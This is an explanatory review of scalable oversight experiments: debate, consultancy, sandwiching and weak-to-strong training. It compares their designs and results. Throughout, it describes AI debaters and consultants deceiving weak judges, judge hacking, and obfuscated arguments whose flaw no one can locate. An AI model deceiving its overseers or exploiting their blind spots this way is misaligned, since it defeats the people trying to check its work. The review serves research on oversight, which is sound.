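# Experimental designs in debate, sandwiching and weak-to-strong studies of scalable oversight: how they differ and whether their results add up

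## What do scalable oversight experiments test, and how are they built?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems accurately when they are more capable than the people or models supervising them. An earlier definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, was the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus to systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. Nearly all the experiments study supervisors who lack ability rather than time.

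*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI assistant that gives a human reviewer a million lines of extremely complicated code to approve or send back. The reviewer could not have written the code and cannot tell by reading it whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Asking the assistant helps only so far, since the reviewer cannot check its answers either. The reviewer's verdict can also affect training, because developers steer today's models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reinforces whatever human raters score highly. If the reviewer approves bad code because it looks sound, the next round of training teaches the assistant to write code that looks sound, whether or not it is.

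To find out whether a procedure helps such a reviewer, an experimenter must compare the reviewer's verdicts with the truth, which nobody knows for the million lines. Experimenters therefore use tasks with known answers, such as exam questions with an answer key, programming problems with a test suite, or stories that other readers have had time to finish. They then find or make a judge who cannot reach the answer alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems and keeps the reference answers out of the training it tests, using them only to measure the results, because a developer who had such answers would train on them directly and would not need a weak judge.

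Every experiment of this sort is therefore a proxy. It has to use questions that somebody can answer, although the questions that motivate the research may be ones nobody can answer. The experimenter arranges for the judge to be weak, and usually stages the dishonesty too by instructing a model to defend a false answer. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, concede that all such results assume that current models can simulate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". A good result on checkable questions is a reason to hope for a good result on uncheckable ones, but it is hard to see how any experiment of this kind could show more than that.

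### Four procedures

In a debate, two instances of a model (or two people) argue before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original rules in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope debate will work because, they claim, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by a superhuman program is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move until the game ends, and then count the score. In a later variant, proposer-critic debate, one side offers an answer and the other comments on it.

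In consultancy, the judge has a single advisor. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate. The consultant argues for an answer the experimenter assigns, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears from one well-informed party that may be misleading them. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer instead. In double consultancy, the judge reads independent arguments for both answers, and the advisors don't respond to each other.

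Sandwiching is an experimental design that allows almost any way of working with a model. Following Cotra's 2021 proposal, the experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the results only at the end. In Cotra's medical example, which Bowman and colleagues borrow, people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only appropriate advice without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. In practice, an answer key often replaces the experts. Michael and colleagues describe their debate study as a variant of sandwiching, so the labels "debate" and "sandwiching" overlap.

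Weak-to-strong training replaces the conversation with labels from a weaker model. Burns and colleagues first train a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. They train a much larger model on those flawed labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels to serve as a ceiling. The experiment measures whether the large model outperforms its teacher by drawing on what it already knew, or copies the teacher's errors. Unlike debate, which tries to improve the supervision, weak-to-strong training leaves it poor and relies on the model to generalise beyond it.

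### A right verdict now, or a reason to be honest

Sudhir and colleagues distinguish two aims of scalable oversight. The first is to check a model's work at the time of use, so that the reviewer catches the bad code when it arrives. The second is to train the model, using the reviewer's verdicts as rewards over many rounds so that honesty becomes its best policy. Many studies state the training aim but measure the check. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) define an oversight protocol (the rules of the procedure) by the training signal it produces, but they measure how often a judge is right about the arguments of models that nobody has trained to debate. They acknowledge that this measure is a stand-in.

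A protocol can produce accurate verdicts without giving the assistant a reason to be honest. If the reviewer approves everything and the assistant happens to be honest, nearly every verdict is right. But the assistant would get just as much approval if it began to lie. Sudhir and colleagues use a case of this kind to argue against measuring a protocol by the judge's accuracy.

A more accurate judge can also be worse for training. A judge who errs four times in ten, purely at random, still favors truth over falsehood on average, and training over enough rounds could pick that up, if slowly. A judge who errs only once in twenty, but always by approving a long wrong answer, could well be the worse teacher, because a model need only learn to write at length. The effect of a judge's errors on training depends on whether they follow a pattern the model can find, which an accuracy figure does not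 show. Exploiting a judge's errors to win approval is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about human judges in particular, whose prior beliefs and biases an advanced system could exploit.

Some work has only one of these aims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) frames the problem as how to reward desired behaviour correctly in superhuman systems, and its argument depends on the claim that a system that does well at the debate game is mostly honest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, a situation much like consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) falls between the two. It tests whether a judge labels a proposed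 answer correctly, because such a label could serve as a reward, but it trains nothing on the labels. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories do not document everything they do, but the public evidence on either aim comes from experiments.

### The seven choices

Anyone who builds one of these experiments has to settle seven things. Two studies of "debate" can differ on most of them.

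Designing an experiment starts with choosing a task. Many debate studies use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study covers nine tasks, from reading comprehension to mathematics and questions about images, while Elasky and colleagues use programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. Carro and colleagues wrote their own pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In some experiments the judge chooses between two ready-made answers, and in others the judge accepts or rejects a single answer that the model produced.

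The judge may be a person or a language model. Michael and colleagues drew their judges from their 19 debaters, twelve of whom were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 judges without expertise in the topics and also had language models judge the same debates. A model is cheaper and faster than a person, but whether it can replace one has to be tested.

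Experiments differ in what makes the judge weaker, which is probably the design choice that is easiest to overlook. Michael and colleagues created an information asymmetry by letting the debaters read the story and showing the judge only the short extracts they quoted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that judges in an earlier study on the same set of questions could read the story, but only for a short time. Other experimenters use a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the judge is less skilled. Sudhir and colleagues add a difference in tools by giving the advisor a calculator that the judge lacks. These setups all stand in for the same future gap between people and machines, but they may not give the same results, because a debater can supply a missing fact in a single quotation but can't supply a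 missing skill that way.

Experimenters can assign each AI advisor a side or let it choose. An advisor with an assigned side must defend the wrong answer half the time, including answers it would never have given. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model prefers and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that even potentially scheming AIs can choose their own side if developers train them to make their answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

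That proviso concerns how much the advisors have been optimised to win. Carro and colleagues' study is inference-only, meaning they prompt existing models and train nothing. Best-of-N sampling adds some optimisation for little extra compute. The experimenter draws several responses and keeps the one a judge rates highest. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues drew four responses and had the debater model itself choose the most persuasive. Full reinforcement learning, which the same group used in their 2026 study, goes much further, adapting the model to one particular judge over many steps.

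The experimenter compares the procedure with a baseline, which may be direct question answering, where the judge gets no help, some form of consultancy, or, in a training study, the same training without an opponent. Carro and colleagues use the judge's own opinion before the debate as the baseline and have no separate unaided group.

The last part of the design is the score, most commonly judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answer. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, because a judge who nearly always agrees can look accurate when most answers are correct. Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better an advisor does by arguing for the truth. Burns and colleagues report the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the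 ceiling that the student closes.

### One question, two experiments

Here is an invented quiz question. A harbour log records six ships in port at dawn, then three arrivals and two departures during the morning. One of the ships that left was the *Marten*, which sailed at 11:40 and came back at 12:20. How many ships were in port at noon? The answer is seven, but anyone who overlooks the *Marten*'s departure will say eight.

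| Choice | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between seven and eight | Accept or reject the answer a model wrote |
| Judge | A person | A small language model |
| Source of weakness | Cannot see the log | Sees the log but counts badly |
| Sides | One answer assigned to each debater | Proposer answers freely, critic attacks |
| Optimisation | None | Many rounds of reinforcement learning |
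| Baseline | Assigned consultancy | The same training without a critic |
| Score | Share of right verdicts | Share of right answers from the trained model |

Experiment A roughly follows the design of Michael and colleagues. The debater defending eight quotes the entry that puts the *Marten* in port at 12:20. The debater defending seven quotes the entry for 11:40, which gives a sensible judge enough to decide. The judge can't see the whole log, and would hardly need the debaters if they could, so the experiment measures whether the two opponents between them quote the decisive line.

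In Experiment B, which is closer to the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge can see the 11:40 entry from the start. The proposer gives a neat tally and answers "eight", and the critic objects that the tally leaves out a departure. The judge, a small model, must decide whether the objection is sound, and its vote becomes the proposer's reward. After thousands of such questions, the experimenter checks whether the proposer has learned to count ships or to write tallies that survive criticism.

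Suppose Experiment A scores 85 per cent, based on verdicts by a person who could not see the log, and Experiment B scores 75 per cent, based on answers by a model that could. We can't tell from these figures which debate went better.

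## What did debate show when the judge could not see the source?

Experiment A hides the harbour log from the judge, a method that dates back to the original debate proposal. In 2018 Irving and colleagues wanted to watch a judge oversee a more capable system, but the systems of the time were mostly weaker than people. They therefore replaced, in their words, "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked and limiting how much of it they could pass on.

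### A game with pixels

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to name a digit from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. In each debate, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge until it had six, or four in the harder version. Neither could misreport a pixel. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely.

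The players were untrained search programs. Before every move, each ran 10,000 simulated continuations and scored them with the judge itself, so both sides could test in advance what would persuade it. The honest player won an image only if it beat all nine possible false digits, which it did on 88.9 per cent of the test images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. These rates depended on making the liar name its digit at the start. When the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

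The players in this game exchange no reasons and only choose which pixels the judge sees, so the whole gain comes from that choice. In most of the lies that succeeded, a player passed off some other digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels containing part of the stroke. An honest player therefore could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. Debates about text have the same limit, since a quotation can prove that a story mentions something but not that the story never mentions it.

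Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk as much as they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice claims that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true, although she has revealed nothing. Irving and colleagues played this only informally and reported no counts, but they found it "extremely difficult to lie". In this game, unlike in the digit experiment, the mere possibility of exposure can make a claim believable.

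### Arguments about stories the judge could open

The first studies to try this with QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced freelance writers read passages of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question, a writer argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and attached one to three short extracts from the passage. The writers worked independently, so this was double consultancy rather than debate.

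The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds for each question and could open the entire story. In one condition they had only the story, in another the story and the extracts, and in a third the story, the extracts and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, or roughly 13,000 judgments if every question went through all three. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for plausibility, workers were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the extracts added and 71.7 per cent with the arguments as well. The conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the extracts helped but adding the arguments did not.

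Parrish and colleagues suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by having ten writers add a counter-argument to each existing argument. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group, who had up to five minutes for each judgment and could again consult the story. They could also abstain, and a bonus scheme rewarded them for doing so when unsure. After reading the counter-arguments, they were right in 72.2 per cent of cases and wrong in 20.7. Judges who had the story and the extracts but no arguments were right in 74.8 per cent and wrong in 17.5. Under a second bonus scheme, which favoured abstaining more strongly, the error rates were almost equal. None of these differences was statistically significant.

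One of their examples shows the difficulty the judges faced. An alien ship is carrying human captives, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The true answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the false one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship complains that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The writer defending the false answer added that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is correct and decisive but can't be shown by quoting an extract.

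### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the interface marked as verbatim. The judge could question both debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop, losing a small part of the score for each extra round. The researchers ran no control group of unaided judges and hardly needed one, because in 91 per cent of debates the judge's opening probabilities were between 45 and 55 per cent, close to chance.

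All 413 sessions had human judges. The judges were right in 84 per cent of the 154 debates between people and in 74 per cent of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies, a difference well within chance.

The gap between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04) is the first evidence that debate helps people on a realistic reading task, but it isn't strong evidence. The researchers devised the consultancy baseline in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the set of participants changed over the same period. Their partial controls can reduce the concern that these changes contributed to the gap, but not remove it.

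GPT-4 showed no gain from debate, and the reasons are fairly clear. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, against 3 per cent for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, whereas judges facing GPT-4 consultants were right 87 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

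### Language models as debaters

A few months later, models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which hid the story from the judge and used only language models as debaters. Because models invent quotations, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched the text apart from punctuation and capitals. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with the same 900-word cap, so neither format could gain an advantage by giving the judge more to read.

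In the main comparison, the debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Each argument was the best of 16 drafts, chosen by a copy that, like the judge, could not see the story. The human judges were 21 annotators, chosen from 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right 88 per cent of the time after debates and 78 per cent after consultancies. Separately, annotators who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, in 480 judgments on 24 other questions. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was right 76 per cent of the time after debates, 54 per cent after consultancies and 48 per cent with no help. When it could read the story, it was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

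Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters get better at winning. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using different amounts of sampling and revision, played them against each other and rated them by their wins, as in chess. Calculating the rating doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could raise it even on questions whose answers nobody knows. Debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the true answer, and GPT-4-Turbo judged their debates more accurately. By contrast, the more persuasive consultants became, the more often the judge got the answer wrong.

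This is the most encouraging result among these studies, because it suggests that pressure to win could push debaters towards the truth. Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence of what would happen if debaters played optimally. All their debaters came from models that developers had already trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for falsehoods.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | What the judge saw of the source | Accuracy without debate (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
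|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Search programs | Image classifier | Six pixels | 59.4 (random pixels) | 88.9 |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 14 writers | 194 crowdworkers | Whole story for 90 seconds | 68.0 (story alone), 73.3 (story and extracts) | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Writers with rebuttals | 16 freelancers | Whole story for up to five minutes | 74.8 (story and extracts) | 72.2 |
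| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Extracts only | 74 (consultancy) | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Extracts only | 80 (consultancy) | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 annotators | Verified quotes only | 60 (no help), 78 (consultancy) | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotes only | 48 (no help), 54 (consultancy) | 76 |

### How much of the gain is retrieval?

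The stories in these experiments run to several thousand words, but a judge who cannot open them sees only a few hundred. Often one line settles the question. A debater who has read the whole story has a motive to find that line and show it to the judge, because the opponent won't. On this account, debate works as evidence retrieval, with two opponents searching the text for the judge.

The recorded causes of wrong verdicts fit this account well. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the failed debates, the most common fault was that the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story (46 per cent). These percentages come from only about 25 failures of each kind, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 161 wrong verdicts.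 In that set, 74 per cent of the failed consultancies involved evidence that the judge could not extract, and the correct debater chose quotes poorly in 67 per cent of the failed debates.

Judges reached better verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates than in the consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (3.5 per cent on average, against 5.8 per cent). One possible reason is that an opponent picks out the passages that matter. Another, which Michael and colleagues suggest, is that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent cannot refute it, so the honest side needs to quote less. The same reasoning applies in the cat-and-dog game when a debater does not use its pixel to refute a claim. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the judge can learn from an opponent's silence only if the opponent could have quoted the story in reply.

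Khan and colleagues came closest to separating evidence from argument. They had GPT-4-Turbo debate with only quotes, only arguments, or both, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with both, and by far the highest with quotes alone, because any text the debaters wrote themselves helped the side that was wrong. The main experiments kept the arguments only because people find debates with them more natural to read.

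That matches the first study by Parrish and colleagues, in which extracts helped and adding arguments did not. The judges in that study were people who could open the story, while the judge here was a model that could not. In both studies, extracts chosen by two opposed parties helped the judge, and the prose around them added nothing or did some harm. The digit game, in which the players had no prose to offer, is consistent with this.

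In Khan and colleagues' human results, judges were 60 per cent accurate with no help, 78 per cent with a single advisor who could quote the story and might be lying, and 88 per cent with two advisors on opposite sides. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore came from giving the judge any informed source, and the rest from adding an opponent. This split is only approximate because the unaided group answered different questions. Given what went wrong in the consultancies, the opponent's ten points probably also came largely from finding relevant passages for the judge. None of these studies tested human judges on a debate consisting only of quotes, with the story hidden, which would settle the question for people.

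Retrieval of this kind would be useful. A person supervising a system that has read a million documents faces the same problem on a larger scale, and could not reach most of the evidence without help. But it works only where the evidence can be shown and checked. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story in which its answer is true, and that a stronger model may also know things it cannot cite. Even on these short stories, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes in 26 per cent of their failed debates.

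### Why did the earliest studies find nothing?

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their result differed from that of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters always risked another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not read the story. Quote checking and the debaters' skill may also explain the difference. Later experiments provide evidence on most of these explanations.

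The number of turns looks like a weak explanation. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and human judges still reached 88 per cent accuracy. When they varied the number with model judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. People may differ from models here, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could expose a lie.

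Letting the judge ask questions doesn't seem to matter much either. In half of Khan and colleagues' human protocols the judge could intervene, and in the other half the judge read a finished transcript. Accuracy in debate was identical. They found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still in doubt.

Quote checking cannot explain the difference, because the extracts in the 2022 studies were also genuine. The writers selected them by highlighting passages, and judges could click on an extract to see it in the story. Checking matters for language models because they make up quotations, and the arguments-only result shows how much is lost without it.

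Debater skill is a more plausible explanation. Michael and colleagues' judges reached 84 per cent accuracy with human debaters but only 78 per cent with GPT-4 debaters, and accuracy also fell when Khan and colleagues had weaker models debate before human judges. Yet the writers in the 2022 studies were experienced, earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, and produced arguments that raters scored above seven out of ten on average. Khan and colleagues' trials with human judges started with GPT-4 without best-of-N sampling, and debate accuracy in those trials never fell below 86 per cent. It would be odd if paid professional writers had argued so much worse than GPT-4, though no experiment has compared the two with the same judges.

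The most likely remaining explanation is the judge's access to the story, and with it the choice of baseline. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the text themselves, so they had less to gain from the debaters' searching. In the two-turn study, the comparison group also had the extracts, so the experiment measured only what argument added to them. Khan and colleagues' quotes-only test made nearly the same comparison, and argument again added nothing. The null results and the later gains are therefore less contradictory than they look. However, this explanation is inferred from studies that differ in several ways at once. A direct test would keep the same questions, debaters and judges and change only whether the judge can open the story.

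Judges also come to fictional stories with no prior opinion, which Michael and colleagues listed among the limits of their study. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests this limit with claims about COVID-19, using judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. It compared 448 debate sessions with 448 consultancy sessions. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy in both groups, so its advantage does not depend on judges having no prior opinion, but the advantage was larger for judges with mainstream beliefs.

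Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hiding any text from the judge. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks, debate did worse than simply prompting a single model on nine of them. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better than when it answered alone. Other factors may have contributed to these failures. The debaters often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers suspected that the weaker judge could not weigh arguments well enough to use them. But the results are also what one would expect if debate had helped on QuALITY mainly because the judge could not see the story. They led Khan and colleagues to recommend QuALITY to other researchers because it forces the judge to rely on the debaters.

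## What did debate show when the judge saw what the debaters saw?

In Experiment B the judge can read the whole harbour log but counts badly, so the critic has to show where the proposer's count goes wrong in a way the judge can follow. Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is about this kind of help, which an experiment barely tests if it hides the story from the judge.

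### Arguments too tangled to refute

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on an early attempt in which people debated short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. To qualify, judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

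In free-form debates, the dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their words meant partway through. Barnes and Christiano therefore made both sides break their arguments into separate claims and narrowed each debate to one disputed claim at a time. They also let a debater question a stand-in for the opponent about what an earlier statement had meant.

These rules reduced evasion, but a debater could still build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose the question is whether a certain enormous number has any factors. Mathematicians can prove that it does without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none below some value X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that.

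In the trick's general form, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these steps is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and the debater need not know which. Each step can then be supported by two more in the same way, so ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, only one of them false. An honest opponent who knows that F is false can reply only that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. A judge who checks ten steps at random will almost always find all ten correct in both cases.

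As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such arguments for every physics problem they were studying. They showed what a skilled liar might do, but they gave no figure for how often judges fell for it and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Later model debates had a more basic problem, which was getting a weak judge to benefit from even a short, simple argument.

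### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate's gains on QuALITY extended to judges who had the text but lacked skill. They turned nine existing question sets, grouped into three families, into two-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer.

In the extractive tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. These tasks were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the debaters also received an expert's explanation of the answer. In the five closed tasks, everyone saw the same thing. These were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and GPQA without the explanation. The multimodal task, MMMU, consisted of college-level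 questions about images that the judge could also see.

The debaters and consultants were Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 judged about equally well. Debates ran for three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words a turn. With 128 questions per task, the full experiment took about five million model calls.

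Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks, though Kenton and colleagues admit that assigned consultancy is easy to beat. The harder comparison is with the same judge answering the question alone.

| Judge | Debate against the judge alone, article hidden (extractive) | Debate against the judge alone, same text for all (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
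| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues discount two of these judges on the closed tasks. They think Gemma 7B is too weak to learn much from any argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters, so its results reveal little about oversight. Of the other two, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no reliable difference. On the image questions, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could serve as judge, debate again did not differ reliably from the unaided judge (p = 0.11).

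The extractive tasks serve as a control within the study. With the same debaters, judges and rules, three of the four judges gained from debate when they could not see the article, which fits the retrieval account of the QuALITY results. Even on these tasks, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself. The comparison is imperfect because the two families of tasks contain different questions. Only GPQA appears in both, and in the extractive version the expert's explanation makes the question much easier as well as giving the debaters something to quote. Still, the pattern agrees with what Khan and colleagues saw when they stopped hiding text from the judge.

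### Where the judges went wrong

To see why debate helped so little on the closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the refutation.

The twelve from TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had read it in a way that suited the false answer. Two were due to bad arguments from the honest debater, two to an inattentive judge, and one to faulty logic, while the last depended on outside facts that the judge couldn't check. These numbers are small, but the logic puzzles show a kind of failure that is rare in hidden-text experiments, where the usual complaint was that nobody had shown the judge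 the decisive line.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the procedure, mostly with little effect. They found no significant difference when they cut the debates from three rounds to one, replaced best-of-four sampling with a single draft, showed the judge worked examples, or let one debater see the other's latest turn before replying. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or did some harm. They suspect that a weak judge then relies on its own poor reasoning over the better reasoning it was shown. They also suspect that developers' fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. Training models to judge debates might therefore help, but they did not test this.

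They then rated five debaters by how often each persuaded the judge, much as Khan and colleagues had. Every debater did better when it argued for the truth. On the extractive tasks, stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy hardly changed with debater strength. Khan and colleagues' most hopeful finding, that more persuasive debaters help the judge reach the truth, therefore looks weaker when the judge can see what the debaters see.

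### Letting the model choose its answer

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters told each advisor which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model chose which answer to defend. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then reused the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched its own. They used these transcripts to represent open consultancy and open debate.

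The model's own answer was right on 88 per cent of the extractive questions, 84 per cent of the closed ones and 71 per cent of those with images. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge agreed with the model somewhat less often than in open consultancy when the model was right, and rejected its answer much more often when it was wrong.

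Debate was no more accurate overall than open consultancy, which gave better verdicts on the extractive tasks. On the others, the strongest judge scored about the same either way, while weaker judges did better with the consultant. On the closed tasks, a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 84 per cent of the time and would approve all of the model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues therefore think the cases where the stronger model is wrong matter most for training. Debate was clearly ahead on those cases, but this advantage comes from sorting old transcripts, and no debater in the experiment was free to choose which answer to defend.

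They say that the evidence for debate would have been strong if it had clearly beaten the unaided judge or matched the judge who could read the article, and that it did neither. Later in 2024, another team repeated part of the experiment by prompting models, without training any. It generated wrong answers and faulty solutions to 100 GSM8K questions and ran single-turn debates with seven debaters and four judges, including GPT-4o. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat the judge alone, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

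The replication also found some evidence that judges favor themselves or related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself as a debater, and Llama2-7B with the larger Llama2-13B. Kenton and colleagues had suspected a similar bias when two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities seemed to warrant. A judge with this bias rewards style or familiarity, which would weaken any link between winning debates and being right.

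### A critic that is free to agree

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues changed the judge's job to accepting or rejecting a single answer from a stronger model, the proposer. A critic, a second copy of the stronger model, first decides whether it agrees with that answer. The proposer and critic then make two rounds of speeches before the judge gives a verdict. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic, and the proposer defends the same answer.

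The tasks are hard. One set is 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests. The other is the 120-puzzle evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer an abstract rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden one. The judge sees the full problem and the full proposed answer, but not the hidden tests or the target grid.

Macro-F1, their preferred score, can differ between two judges with the same accuracy. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge who accepts every answer is 80 per cent accurate but catches no mistakes. A second judge who accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is also 80 per cent accurate, but has a higher macro-F1.

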